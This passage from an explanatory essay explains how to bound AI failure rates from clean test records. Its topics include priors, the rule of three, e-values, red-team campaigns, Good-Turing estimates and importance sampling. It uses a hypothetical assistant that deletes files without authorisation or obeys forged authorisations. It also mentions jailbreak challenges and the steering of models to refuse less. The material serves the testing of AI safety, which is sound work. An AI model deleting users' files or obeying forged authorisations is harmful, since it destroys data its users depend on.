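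A company's managers can ignore that problem, because they want to know the probability that files will be safe tomorrow. On Laplace's assumption, 3,000 clean trials raise the probability that the next task will go well from 0.5 to 0.9997, and it doesn't matter to them whether some other statement became less probable at the same time. Their main difficulty is that this figure depends on Laplace's prior, which they had to assume.

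### Where does the prior come from?

Critics of Bayesian methods say that the prior is arbitrary, so the posterior is too. Laplace meant his prior to express ignorance, but it spreads probability evenly over failure rates, which puts 90 per cent of it on rates above one in ten. Someone equally ignorant could spread the probability evenly over powers of ten of the failure rate and reach very different conclusions. Jeffreys's prior, another standard choice for people without information, gives more weight to rates near 0 and 1. Under this prior, after 3,000 clean trials, the probability of a day of a million tasks without a failure is about 0.055, roughly 18 times Laplace's figure. Littlewood and Strigini tried to represent ignorance more completely by making the prior as weak as possible, and found that it gives no usable prediction after a clean record.

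The traditional reply is that evidence eventually overwhelms the prior. Suppose two people both think that the assistant either never fails or fails once in 100,000 tasks, but one gives "never" a probability of 0.1 and the other 0.9. A million clean trials would raise both probabilities above 0.999, but the 3,000 trials that the company ran raise them only to 0.103 and 0.903. The reply is therefore correct in the long run but of little help to anyone who must decide before release. It also fails for a person who gave "never" a prior of zero.

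Another reply is that a prior can rest on its own evidence, such as the record of similar systems or a mathematical proof about part of the software. Littlewood and Strigini insist that a strong prior needs a scientific foundation of this kind. This is easier to find for the tenth version of a railway signal than for a new AI model.

Giving up priors does not remove the difficulty. Littlewood and Strigini note that classical methods, which use no prior, generally agree with theirs to within a factor of ten unless the Bayesian starts with very strong beliefs. Neither approach can support billion-hour claims. Littlewood and Strigini prefer the Bayesian calculation because it gives the probability of a failure in future use, which is what people care about, and because it makes the starting beliefs explicit. Conservative Bayesian inference reduces these beliefs to a few that critics can examine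 one by one, but someone still has to justify the 0.75.

The objection is strongest when the company chooses its own prior, since it can pick one that gives the answer it wants. A regulator can limit this by fixing the prior before the test, or can reverse the calculation, as Littlewood and Strigini did, and work out what the company must have believed beforehand. Suppose the company reports a 95 per cent probability that its assistant never fails, where the alternative is that it fails once in 100,000 trials. If the test consisted of 3,000 clean trials, the company's prior must have been 94.9 per cent. The regulator should then ask for the evidence behind that prior, because the test added only a tenth of a percentage point.

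## What failure rate a clean record rules out

A regulator who does not want to argue about priors can ask only which failure rates would have made 3,000 clean trials very improbable. One line of algebra answers this and gives the upper confidence limit on the failure rate.

### The exact limit and the rule of three

At a failure rate of p, the probability of n clean independent trials is (1 − p)ⁿ, which shrinks as p grows. The testers choose a small number α, usually 0.05, and find the rate at which the probability has shrunk to α:

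(1 − p)ⁿ = α, so p = 1 − α^(1/n)

For the file assistant's 3,000 clean trials, the upper limit on the failure rate is 1 − 0.05^(1/3000) = 0.000998, or about one in 1,000. At any higher rate, a clean record would have had a probability below 5 per cent.

There is a shortcut. The natural logarithm of 0.05 is −2.996, and for small p the logarithm of 1 − p is very nearly −p. Taking logarithms of both sides therefore gives np ≈ 3, or

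p ≈ 3/n

This is the rule of three, which James Hanley and Abby Lippman-Hand presented to doctors in 1983. The limit it gives is slightly too high for small samples. With ten clean trials it gives 30 per cent, while the exact limit is 26 per cent, but by a few hundred trials the difference hardly matters. Testers who want 99 per cent confidence replace the 3 with 4.6. Those who report the upper end of a two-sided 95 per cent interval use 3.7, so a reader needs to know which kind of limit a company has used.

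By the rule of three, the limit on the failure rate after n clean trials still allows an average of three failures in the next n. For the file assistant, three failures in 3,000 tasks would mean about 1,000 unauthorised deletions a day. To lower the limit to one deletion a day, the company would need three million clean trials, which is as many tasks as the assistant handles in three days of ordinary use.

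Doctors face the same problem when no patient has yet had a particular complication. *Confidence intervals for maximum unseen probabilities, with application to sequential sampling design* (2026) cites advice from the 1990s that they should report an upper limit on the risk in such cases, and that the usual margin of error can mislead when events are rare. That margin is proportional to the square root of the number of events, so it is zero when there have been none, which makes the operation look perfectly safe.

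Some AI researchers now report such limits. *Refuse, Decompose, Refresh* (2026) describes checking an evaluation method for false alarms and finding none in 20 components. It reports an upper limit of 13.9 per cent on the false-alarm rate and warns that the method may still raise false alarms.

### Three meanings of 0.95

Three people could look at the 3,000 clean trials and each write 0.95 next to the claim that the assistant fails in fewer than one task in 1,000.

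| Reading | Calculation | What the number is |
|---|---|---|
| Severity | 1 − 0.999³⁰⁰⁰ = 0.9503 | The probability that this test would have shown a failure if the true rate were one in 1,000 |
| Confidence level | 0.95, chosen beforehand | The share of tests, at least, in which a limit computed this way is not below the true rate |
| Bayesian posterior, from an even prior | 1 − 0.999³⁰⁰¹ = 0.9503 | The probability that this assistant's failure rate is below one in 1,000 |

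The severity and the confidence level agree because both depend on how probable a clean record is at a failure rate of one in 1,000. The Bayesian figure is almost the same because spreading the prior evenly over all failure rates has the same effect as adding one more clean trial. But only the Bayesian figure is a probability about this assistant's failure rate. Zhao and colleagues write that classical and Bayesian confidence have "radically different meanings", although people use either to make decisions.

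With a different prior, the probability that the company's assistant never fails can differ from the severity and confidence level, which don't depend on base rates. Suppose that 19 out of 20 assistants of this kind fail once in 1,000 tasks and the twentieth never fails. After 3,000 clean trials, the severity and confidence level are still 0.95, but the probability that the company has an assistant that never fails is only 0.51.

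The rule for ending the test can also make the confidence level and severity differ from the Bayesian posterior. Suppose the testers compute the 95 per cent limit after every trial and stop as soon as it falls below one in 1,000. They can stop after 2,995 trials without a failure. After one failure they need about 4,740 trials in all, after two about 6,300, and after three about 7,750. An assistant whose true failure rate is exactly one in 1,000 has a 5 per cent chance of passing at the first of these points, but an 11 per cent chance of having passed by the fourth. If the testers keep going indefinitely, it will certainly pass. Under this stopping rule, the stated 95 per cent is wrong as a confidence level and as a severity. The Bayesian posterior does not change, because it depends only on the prior and the trial results, not on what the testers would have done after other results.

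### How many clean trials a claim needs

Kaur reverses the calculation to find how often a faulty model would pass. A model that gives a harmful answer to one prompt in 1,000 has a 59.4 per cent chance of giving none on a list of 520 prompts. A company that took such a pass as proof of a rate below one in 1,000 would therefore approve this model more often than not.

The table gives Kaur's sample sizes for clean records. In the rows about odds, the two hypotheses are the failure rate at the top of the column and half that rate.

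| What the clean record must do | 1 in 100 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Double the odds of the lower rate | 138 | 1,386 | 13,862 | 138,629 |
| Be less than 5 per cent probable at the rate shown | 299 | 2,995 | 29,956 | 299,572 |
| Multiply the odds of the lower rate by 10 | 458 | 4,602 | 46,049 | 460,514 |
| Multiply the odds of the lower rate by 100 | 915 | 9,204 | 92,097 | 921,028 |

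Each column requires ten times as many trials as the one before, because a fault that is ten times rarer takes, on average, ten times as many trials to appear. The file assistant's 3,000 trials without a failure are just enough to rule out a failure rate of one in 1,000 at the 5 per cent standard. But they raise the odds that its rate is one in 2,000 rather than one in 1,000 by a factor of only 4.5, because even an assistant with the lower rate would have a clean record less than a quarter of the time. How large a factor the company should require depends on how much harm a wrong decision would do.

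Any number of clean trials supports some upper limit on the failure rate, so a company can make an honest statement even after a small test. With 520 clean prompts, it can say with 95 per cent confidence that the rate is below one in 174. Kaur recommends publishing this figure instead of the sentence "we observed no harmful outputs", and points out that doing so costs a laboratory nothing.

Kaur also compared eight widely used suites of test prompts with these requirements. The largest has 2,100 prompts and the smallest 250. Seven of the eight are large enough for a clean result to rule out a failure rate of one in 100 at the 5 per cent standard, but none is large enough to rule out one in 1,000. A model with a failure rate of one in 1,000 would pass StrongREJECT, which has 313 prompts, 73 per cent of the time.

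Comparing two models takes even more prompts. Suppose a laboratory says that a new model gives harmful answers half as often as the old one, in 0.5 per cent of cases instead of 1 per cent. The smallest of these suites would have a 15 per cent chance of detecting that difference, and the largest would have a 59 per cent chance. For an 80 per cent chance, the laboratory would need about 3,700 prompts for each model. A suite large enough to show that a model's rate is below 1 per cent can therefore be too small to show that the rate has halved.

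These results follow from the suites' sizes and from failure rates that Kaur assumed, so they don't measure the quality of the prompts. The suites also measure different things. One consists of multiple-choice questions, and the items that Kaur counted from another are harmless requests, which testers use to find models that refuse too much. Better prompts help only if they make a faulty model fail more often, which moves the test to a column further left in the table.

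### When a clean record outweighs a failure

Kaur shows that one observed failure is more informative than any clean record only when failures are rare. The next table again compares a failure rate with half that rate, for 520 prompts, and gives the factor by which each result changes the odds.

| Higher of the two rates | Failures expected at that rate | Clean record | Exactly one failure |
|---|---|---|---|
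| 1 in 100 | 5.2 | 13.7 in favour of the lower rate | 6.8 in favour of the lower rate |
| 1 in 200 | 2.6 | 3.7 in favour of the lower rate | 1.8 in favour of the lower rate |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.52 | 1.3 in favour of the lower rate | 1.5 in favour of the higher rate |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.05 | 1.03 in favour of the lower rate | 1.95 in favour of the higher rate |

A clean record is strong evidence against a model being risky if a risky model would be expected to fail five times, but weak evidence if it would be expected to fail only 0.05 times. In the second case, a failure would be surprising under either hypothesis, but it would be nearly twice as probable under the higher failure rate, so it would nearly double the odds of that rate.

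The two kinds of result are equally strong when the number of failures expected at the higher rate is about 0.7 (the natural logarithm of 2). For 520 prompts, that means a rate of one in 750. For the file assistant's 3,000 trials, it is about one in 4,300, because a longer test can provide evidence about rarer faults.

Kaur's result is less reassuring than it sounds, because in the top two rows the single failure also supports the safer hypothesis. A clean record outweighs a failure that counts against the system only if the expected number of failures is between about 0.7 and 1.4, which for 520 prompts is a narrow range of failure rates, from one in 750 to one in 375.

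None of this helps a company that claims its assistant never deletes without authorisation, since one accepted failure still refutes that claim.

### Prompts from the same template

These figures assume independent trials, but test writers often produce thousands of tasks by filling in a few templates, such as "I'm running out of space in [folder], can you sort it out?" If the assistant handles one version correctly, it will probably handle the others too, so the later versions add less information than the first.

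Statisticians who design surveys correct for this with the design effect:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × ρ

Here m is the number of tasks made from each template. The correlation ρ measures how alike the results within a template are, from 0 if they are independent to 1 if they are always the same. The effective sample size is the total number of tasks divided by the design effect.

Suppose the testers made their 3,000 tasks from 120 templates, with 25 tasks each, and ρ is 0.1. The design effect is 1 + 24 × 0.1 = 3.4, so the 3,000 tasks give about as much information as 880 independent ones. The limit from the rule of three rises from one in 1,000 to about one in 290, which allows about 3,400 deletions a day. If ρ were 1, the testers would in effect have run 120 trials, and the limit would be about one in 40.

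Kaur warns that this is only a first approximation, because the design effect measures how much an average varies, not how probable a clean record is. A better method gives each template its own failure rate, drawn from a common distribution. The usual version, the beta-binomial model, gives a limit of about one in 490 with the same numbers. The approximation set the limit too high here, though ignoring the templates would have set it too low by a factor of two.

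The value of ρ is hard to estimate after a clean test, because testers estimate it by checking whether failures cluster in some templates, and a clean record has no failures. They could instead run the same tasks on an older version that sometimes fails, or assume a cautious value.

Companies rarely publish enough for outsiders to make the correction. Kaur discusses the 2023 report on Anthropic's language model Claude 2, in which testers counted four harmful cases among 328 prompts. If the prompts are independent, the rate per prompt is probably between 0.33 and 3.09 per cent. But the testers sampled five answers to each prompt, 1,640 in all, and the report does not include the number of harmful answers. Users receive answers, so the rate per answer matters more to them, but nobody outside the company can calculate it.

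### Evidence that can stop at any time

Testers who keep checking the limit and stop once it is low enough will approve too many faulty assistants. Fixing the number of trials in advance prevents this, but it wastes trials if the assistant fails at once, and it keeps testers from running more if the result is almost good enough. A different calculation, based on betting, lets them stop whenever they choose.

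Suppose a doubter says that the assistant fails at least once in 1,000 tasks. A supporter stakes one pound on the claim that it never fails, at odds that would be fair if the rate were exactly one in 1,000. After each clean trial, the stake is multiplied by 1/0.999. After a failure, the supporter loses everything. On average, the bet neither gains nor loses if the rate is one in 1,000, since

0.999 × (1/0.999) + 0.001 × 0 = 1

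and it loses on average if the rate is higher.

The stake reaches £20 after 2,995 clean trials. If the doubter is right, the probability that it reaches £20 is at most one in 20, however long the betting goes on. If the probability were higher, the supporter could make a profit on average by planning to stop at £20, but the game offers no average profit. The supporter may therefore check the stake after every trial and stop at any point. If the stake has reached £20, the testers can reject the claim that the failure rate is at least one in 1,000, with at most a 5 per cent risk of error.

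Statisticians call the stake an e-value, a quantity that is never negative and whose average is at most 1 if the hypothesis being tested is true. In this bet it equals the likelihood ratio of "never" to "one in 1,000", and it reaches 20 at the same number of trials as Kaur's 5 per cent standard. The freedom to stop therefore requires no extra trials when the record is unbroken.

This calculation combines refutation with a measure of evidence. The supporter backs a bold claim that any trial could refute, and a single failure permanently reduces the stake to zero. Unlike Popper's degree of corroboration, the stake does not depend on how probable people thought the clean record was beforehand, and it comes with a guaranteed error rate. At £20 the testers can reject the doubter's claim, but they have not established "never", because a supporter who bet on a failure rate of one in a million would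 have won almost the same amount.

A supporter who expects an occasional failure can bet more cautiously, on a failure rate of one in 10,000. Each clean trial then multiplies the stake by 0.9999/0.999, and each failure cuts it to a tenth. The stake takes about 3,330 clean trials to reach £20 instead of 2,995, but the supporter can recover from a failure with about 2,560 more clean trials. The supporter must choose the bet before seeing the results. Someone who loses everything and starts again with a new pound has to count the lost pound too.

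*Automated Hypothesis Validation with Agentic Sequential Falsifications* (Huang, Jin and colleagues, 2025) uses e-values to combine different kinds of test. Its system, POPPER, uses language models to design and run experiments on a scientific hypothesis. One example tested the hypothesis that a gene called ZAP70 regulates the production of a protein in the immune system. The first experiment found no evidence for the hypothesis and lowered the combined e-value to 0.5. The second raised it to 2.67, the third produced no result, and the fourth raised it to 30.8.

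Despite its name, the system tries to refute the opposite of the researchers' hypothesis, that the gene has no such role, and counts success as support for theirs. Popper wanted scientists to try to refute their own bold claims. In the bet on the file assistant, the trials test both sides, because one failure refutes the claim that the assistant never fails, and a long run without failures makes the doubter's failure rate implausible.

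Once testers have found a failure and prepared for it, they may care more about kinds of failure they haven't yet seen. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) gives an upper limit on the probability that the next session will contain such a failure. The problem resembles estimating how likely the next animal seen in a forest is to belong to a species not yet seen there, and statisticians have had a method for that since 1953.

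In this method, only new kinds of failure count against the bet. Many of these turn up early in testing and would ruin a bet that began on the first trial. Li and colleagues therefore divide the stake among bets that begin at different trials, so early discoveries ruin only the bets already running. On records of real sessions with AI coding agents, the limits from this method were lower than those from the older method, even though the older limits were valid only for a test whose length was fixed in advance.

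The result depends on what counts as a new kind of failure. The testers might treat a deletion after "the disk is full" and one after "tidy up" as one kind or two, and the broader their categories are, the sooner they can stop. Li and colleagues suggest, as one option, counting a failure as new if the safeguards already in place would not have dealt with it, which the company can check.

### Rates too low to test for

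For some systems, even a perfect test record cannot come close to establishing the required failure rate. Butler and Finelli's *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993) considers flight software that must have no more than a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. Software that just met this limit would run for an average of ten billion hours, or 1.14 million years, before failing. Testers running 10,000 copies at once would still expect to wait 114 years to see a failure.

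Butler and Finelli also examined two ways of shortening the test. One is to repair each fault that appears and extrapolate from the improvement. In one experiment, a program's failure probability per input fell from 0.98 after the first repair to 0.0008 after the sixth. If that trend continued, the program would need 23 repairs to be reliable enough, but finding the twenty-third fault alone would take about 340,000 years.

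The other way is to test faster than real time, which can work for a system that receives few inputs. If a program has to respond only once a month and each test takes a tenth of a second, testing would take about 16 days. Flight software handles ten or more inputs a second, so this approach saves testers almost no time.

A file assistant is easier to test than flight software, because the company can run thousands of copies on artificial folders. At a million tasks a day, it could collect in three days the three million clean trials needed for a limit of one in a million. But for a limit that allows no more than one deletion in ten years of use, it would need three times as many clean trials as the tasks it expects in that period, or about 11 billion, which would take 30 years at the same speed. Someone or something also has to check every result, and Butler and Finelli note that deciding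 whether an answer is correct often takes longer than producing it.

Engineers sometimes combine safeguards to reach very low failure rates. Suppose an unauthorised deletion happens only if both the assistant and a separate filter fail, and each has passed its own 3,000 trials. Multiplying their limits of 3/3,000 gives one in a million, but only if the two fail independently. Butler and Finelli argue that nobody can justify this assumption for separately written programs at such low rates, since the same difficult input may defeat both. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (2026) describes a limit for two such safeguards that doesn't assume independence. It adds the numbers of trials instead of multiplying the limits, which gives 3/6,000, or one in 2,000. This is 500 times higher than one in a million.

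### The record of driverless cars

A longer clean record rules out lower failure rates. *Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016) applies this to driverless cars. Americans were dying on the roads at a rate of 1.09 per 100 million miles. By the rule of three, a driverless fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95 per cent confidence, that its rate was no higher. Google's fleet of 55 cars had by then driven itself about 1.3 million miles. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need 12.5 years to reach 275 million.

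That was the best case. To estimate a death rate of this size to within 20 per cent, testers would have to observe about 96 deaths, which would take 8.8 billion miles and 400 years. Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers could not test-drive the cars enough before release to prove that they caused few enough deaths. Injuries and crashes are much more common, so a few million miles without one would be enough to show that the cars were safe enough on those measures.

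Google's project became Waymo, whose cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026, almost exactly the distance that Kalra and Paddock calculated. Even with no deaths, the upper limit on the death rate would have been 1.10 per 100 million miles, slightly above the human rate they used. But there has been at least one death. *Data: Waymo robotaxis in Phoenix crash less than humans* (2026) describes a crash in September 2025 in which a motorcyclist ran into the back of a Waymo car, fell into the road and was hit by another car, whose driver fled.

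The Waymo car may not have been to blame, but the human death rate also includes deaths that were somebody else's fault. With one death, the limit rises to 1.75 per 100 million miles, and a fleet would need to drive about 435 million miles to bring it down to 1.09. Waymo says it has not yet driven far enough to make a separate claim about deaths.

The claim about serious injuries is much stronger. Waymo reports 95 per cent fewer crashes with a serious injury or a death than human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas. The published figures imply about three such crashes, compared with 58 expected for human drivers. If Waymo's true average for this distance were eight, the chance of seeing three or fewer would be only about 4 per cent. Chance is therefore a poor explanation for the difference, even if the human figure is somewhat wrong.

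Waymo reports 0.67 crashes with any injury per million miles, compared with 3.77 for human drivers, a reduction of 82 per cent. The human figure includes an adjustment for the estimated 32 per cent of injury crashes that nobody reports to the police. Without the adjustment, the reduction would still be about 74 per cent.

An independent study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, an American research body funded by insurers, supports the direction of these results. It examined about 50 million of Waymo's driverless miles. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) reports 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers. ConsumerAffairs' *Waymo driverless cars crash less often than human drivers, IIHS study finds* (2026) reports that injury crashes were 81 per cent less frequent. The results differed by city, from 76 per cent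 fewer crashes in Phoenix to 4 per cent more in Austin, where the sample was small. The researchers could not calculate such rates for other companies, which do not have to publish their mileage.

These records support the claim that Waymo's cars have had far fewer injury crashes than human drivers on the city streets where they operate. Waymo's comparison leaves out motorways, and its cities have little snow. The comparison also combines the miles of many software versions, because separating them would leave too few miles for each. The latest version, which today's passengers ride with, has driven only part of the 271 million miles, so applying the whole record to it assumes that the updates did not make the cars worse.

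A low crash rate also does not show that the cars obey every traffic rule. Waymo's cars had driven past stopped school buses whose red lights were flashing, and the company said it had installed corrected software throughout its fleet by 17 November 2025. According to The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query* (2026), the American road safety regulator opened an inquiry on 6 November 2026 into whether the correction had worked, and said that most of the reported incidents had happened after 17 November 2025. Confirming even one of those later incidents would refute the claim that the correction stopped the behaviour altogether. The correction may still have made such incidents rarer, since the fleet has driven many more miles since then. To find out, the regulator would need to know how often the cars met a stopped school bus before and after the change. Waymo reported no collisions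 in these incidents, so they would not have appeared in the crash figures.

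## Searching for failures compared with sampling at random

Waymo's mileage gives a crash rate because the cars were making ordinary journeys. A red team that tests the file assistant chooses its requests in order to cause deletions. This directed search usually finds failures sooner than random sampling, but the company can't use the share of these requests that lead to a deletion to predict how many files its customers will lose, because customers send different requests. Sampling tasks at random from actual use gives a failure rate, but it usually misses rare faults.

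A follower of Popper would use every test for directed search, because one accepted deletion refutes the claim that deletions never happen, while someone who wants to bound the failure rate would test random tasks. Software engineers argued about this choice long before anyone tested a language model.

### Dividing up the inputs

Partition testing had a good reputation in the 1980s. Testers divide the possible inputs into classes that they expect the program to treat alike, and try one or a few inputs from each. For the file assistant, one class might be requests to rename a file in a shared folder. If all the inputs in a class succeed or fail together, one test is enough for that class. But Hamlet and Taylor (1990) point out in *Partition Testing Does Not Inspire Confidence* that testers cannot be sure of this unless they already know where the failures are.

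Starting from an earlier model by Duran and Ntafos, Hamlet and Taylor compared how often partition testing and random testing found at least one failure in the same number of simulated tests. Random testing was at least 80 per cent as effective however they varied the model's settings. In one case, 32 random tests did as well as 25 partition tests. Partition testing gained a clear advantage only when testers drew some classes narrowly around inputs that were likely to fail. The benefit came from the testers' suspicions about where failures lay, and covering every class added little. Hamlet and Taylor therefore recommend extra tests for code that has failed before, code that the least experienced programmer wrote, and code that makes a programmer uneasy.

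Tests like these are poor evidence of reliability. To be 99 per cent confident that a program fails less than once in a million uses, testers need about 4.6 million random trials without a failure. Hamlet and Taylor calculate that one successful test in each of 100 classes supports only the claim that the program fails less than about once in 25 uses, however well the testers chose the classes.

Fault-finding tests also lose their value as engineers fix the faults they find. Once the company has retrained its assistant to leave files alone after "the disk is full", passing that test again shows little more than that the repair worked. Hamlet and Taylor particularly distrust release tests made up of old fault-finding tests. They still want testers to search deliberately for catastrophic failures, because these may be so rare that they would otherwise first appear in use.

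### Counting the failures that remain

Finding at least one failure is a strange goal for a company that intends to repair whatever it finds. In *Evaluating Testing Methods by Delivered Reliability*, Frankl, Hamlet, Littlewood and Strigini (1998) instead asked how often a program would still fail in use after programmers had repaired everything the tests exposed. They treat a fault as a set of failing inputs that one repair fixes, because programmers can often repair the same failure in several ways and disagree about what was wrong.

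Each fault has a failure rate in use, q, and a detection rate, d, which is the probability that a single test exposes it. After T independent tests and the resulting repairs, the expected failure rate is

Σ qᵢ × (1 − dᵢ)ᵀ

Each term is the rate that one fault contributes, multiplied by the probability that every test missed it. In random sampling, d equals q, because tests trigger a fault as often as users do. Directed search makes d larger than q for faults that testers have thought of, and often smaller for the others.

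Suppose an early version of the file assistant has two faults. It misreads one in 500 ordinary clean-up requests as permission to delete, and it obeys forged authorisations, which appear in one task in 100,000. The red team rarely tries ordinary clean-up requests, so only one in 2,000 of its requests exposes the first fault, while one in 50 exposes the second. The table gives the expected number of unauthorised deletions per day, at a million tasks a day.

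| Fault | Before testing | After 1,000 random tasks and repairs | After 1,000 directed requests and repairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misreads clean-up requests | 2,000 | 270 | 1,213 |
| Obeys forged authorisations | 10 | 9.9 | Almost 0 |
| Total | 2,010 | 280 | 1,213 |

Random sampling works much better here because it will probably find the fault that causes nearly all the damage. But if the engineers had already repaired the misreading, another 1,000 random tasks would leave 9.9 of the remaining ten deletions a day, while 1,000 directed requests would almost certainly get rid of them all.

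The red team's figures would mislead the company in the first case. Before any repairs, about 2 per cent of its requests succeed, ten times the failure rate in use. Once the engineers have dealt with forgeries, the red team's success rate drops to 0.05 per cent. This looks like a large improvement, but the number of files customers lose each day falls only from 2,010 to 2,000. Frankl and colleagues call this the "debugger's nightmare".

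Which method is better can also change during testing. In one of their examples, a program has one fault with a failure rate of one in 1,000 and 19 others with rates of one in 10,000 each. Directed tests are good at finding the first fault and very bad at finding the rest. After 400 tests, the directed method leaves a slightly lower expected failure rate than the random method, 0.00226 compared with 0.00250. The rates are equal at about 1,318 tests, and after 10,000 the random method's is much lower, 0.0007 compared with 0.0019. The testers would not know when to switch methods, because that depends on faults they haven't found.

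Frankl and colleagues assume that testers notice every failure, that every repair works, and that all failures matter equally. A company might reasonably reject the last assumption. If a forged authorisation lets an outsider wipe the whole archive, ten such cases a day could be worse than 2,000 lost drafts. Forgeries would also stop being rare as soon as somebody published one that worked.

When a program is already very reliable, random tests rarely produce a failure, so directed search is the only practical way to improve it further. Frankl and colleagues add that the search cannot show whether it has made the program more reliable. Showing that requires a fresh random sample, drawn after the last repair. Böhme recommends that engineers use each flaw they discover to correct both the system and the method that missed it, which can improve later tests.

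### A hundred probes as one trial

A red team that finds no failures can measure its effort by counting its requests if they came from a fixed list of unrelated requests. The count is misleading when an expert adapts each request to the last reply, because an expert who starts with the wrong idea about the assistant may spend the whole session refining it.

Kaur counts the whole of such a campaign as one trial. To repeat it independently, someone has to start from the beginning, with a different operator or random seed and nothing carried over. Kaur thinks evaluators are most likely to misuse these calculations in their own favour by counting the requests separately.

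Suppose half of all experts would find an approach that makes the assistant delete a file within 100 requests, and the other half never would. A campaign of 100 requests by one expert then has an even chance of ending without a deletion. If it does, anyone who treated the requests as independent would report, with 95 per cent confidence, that fewer than 3 per cent of such requests cause a deletion. Counted as one trial, the campaign shows only, with the same confidence, that fewer than 95 per cent of similar campaigns would cause one. Five campaigns without a deletion, each by a different expert, lower this limit to 45 per cent, and 59 lower it to 5 per cent.

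These limits apply to the success rate of a campaign, which a company needs to know if it is worried about a determined attacker, but not to the failure rate on ordinary tasks. The way of counting does not affect a refutation, because one deletion on the hundredth request refutes "never" just as well as one on the first.

Anthropic's public jailbreak challenge had 339 participants, who held 300,000 conversations. The number of participants is a better count of independent trials, and four of them passed every level, a success rate of 1.2 per cent. Even 339 is too high a count if participants exchanged tips. Runs of an automated attacker also aren't independent when it stores successful requests and reuses them in the next run.

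When a customer works with the file assistant all afternoon, the requests are not separate trials if earlier ones affect how it handles later ones. Frankl and colleagues suggest treating the whole sequence of inputs to an interactive program after a fresh start as a single test.

### Estimating what nobody has found yet

The 1953 method for unseen species, called the Good–Turing estimate, also applies to unseen kinds of failure. Suppose testers run 3,000 sessions, drawn as they occur in use, and see a number of kinds of failure, six of which appear only once. The estimated probability that the next session shows a new kind is

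number of kinds seen exactly once / number of sessions = 6/3,000 = 0.2 per cent

I. J. Good, who published the method, credited the idea to Alan Turing. The method works because a person who had seen all but one of the 3,000 sessions would find something new in the remaining one only if it contained one of the six kinds that appear once. Six sessions contain one of these kinds, so the chance that a further session shows something new should be about six in 3,000.

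At a million sessions a day, a probability of 0.2 per cent means about 2,000 failures a day of kinds that the testers never saw. The estimate doesn't show whether these failures belong to one common kind that the testers were unlucky to miss or to hundreds of rare ones. Because it is based on only six kinds, it could easily be wrong by a factor of two. It also isn't an upper limit, since it is zero whenever the testers see no failures, even though 3,000 trials without a failure are compatible with a failure rate of up to one in 1,000.

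The estimate works only if every session comes from the same source, and an adaptive search breaks this condition. Suppose the testers reproduce each of the six rare failures once to make sure it was real. If the repeats go into the record, no kind of failure appears only once, and the estimate drops from 0.2 per cent to zero even though the testers have learned nothing about the failures they haven't found. Red teams routinely repeat failures in this way because they try variations on whatever has just worked.

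Software testers met the same bias in fuzzing, the practice of feeding a program huge numbers of generated inputs to make it crash. In 2018, Marcel Böhme proposed that testers treat fuzzing as a search for new species and use such estimates to decide when to stop. But many fuzzers keep any input that reaches new code and build later inputs from it. Their chance of finding a particular error therefore rises as they run, and early results make further discoveries look less likely than they are. Böhme and two colleagues reported in 2021 that the usual estimates were much too low for such fuzzers, so an engineer who relied on them would stop too early.

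A company can avoid the problem by keeping the red team's results separate from those used for the estimate. The red team can then adapt as much as it likes, while the estimate uses only sessions that testers drew at random and ran once each.

### Sampling where failures are common

In simulated tests of aircraft and driverless cars, engineers call the search for a single failure falsification. *Model-based Validation as Probabilistic Inference* (Delecki, Corso and Kochenderfer, 2023) notes that these searches tend to converge on one failure, such as the most extreme or the most likely. One failure is enough to refute "this car never hits a pedestrian", but engineers also want to know what other ways the car can hit one, and how often it does. For this they need a sample of failures in which likelier ones appear more often.

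One way to get the rate is importance sampling, which researchers have applied to both kinds of vehicle. Testers sample from an altered system that fails often, and then correct for the alteration. If p(x) is the probability that the real system produces the output x, and q(x) is the probability that the altered one does, the estimate from k samples is

(1/k) × Σ h(x) × p(x)/q(x)

where h(x) is 1 if the output is a failure and 0 if it is not.

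Suppose the real assistant deletes a file in one run in 10,000 on a certain request, and an altered copy does so in half its runs. In 500 runs of the real assistant, testers have a 95 per cent chance of seeing no deletions. In 500 runs of the copy, they see about 250, and they weight each deletion as 0.0001/0.5 = 0.0002 of a failure. The estimated failure rate for the real assistant is then 250 × 0.0002/500, or one in 10,000. If the copy happens to delete the file 270 times, the estimate rises only to 1.08 in 10,000.

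Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, applied this to five fairly small language models with public weights. They altered the internal signals in a copy of each model to make it less likely to refuse, and tuned the alteration to keep the copy close to the original. On a benchmark of 313 harmful requests, their estimates largely agreed with those from running the original model 10,000 times per request, but needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples. For example, they could estimate probabilities of around one in 10,000 from 500 samples.

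Their results also show that testing one answer per request can miss most of the requests that a model will sometimes answer harmfully. One of the models, Llama-3.1-8B, gave a harmful answer to 1.6 per cent of the requests when the researchers took only its most probable answer to each. When they drew 10,000 answers to each request, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74 per cent.

The correction can go wrong without visible signs. Suppose the real assistant deletes files in two ways, each with a probability of one in 20,000. The altered copy often deletes in the first way but uses the second only once in a million runs. Nearly every set of 500 runs will then contain no deletions of the second kind, and the estimate will be half the true rate. Rarely, a set will include one, and that single deletion will count as 50 failures and push the estimate above 10 per cent. The average over many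 sets is correct, but a company that runs the procedure once will almost certainly get the low figure.

Scoring errors also matter more for rare failures. If the program that judges the outputs wrongly flags one harmless answer in 1,000, a true rate of one in 10,000 will look about eleven times as high. Angell and colleagues used language models as judges and acknowledge that these make mistakes. They could also check their method only where 10,000 ordinary runs had produced some failures, so nobody has confirmed the much smaller probabilities they report for some requests.

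Each estimate applies to only one wording of a request, and users may word it differently. Angell and colleagues had another model reword each request 25 times, without trying to make harmful answers more likely. The probability of a harmful answer often changed by several orders of magnitude, and in one case it rose ten-thousandfold. To get a failure rate for the assistant in use, the company would therefore have to average such estimates over a random sample of customers' requests.

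### Models that outsiders can only query

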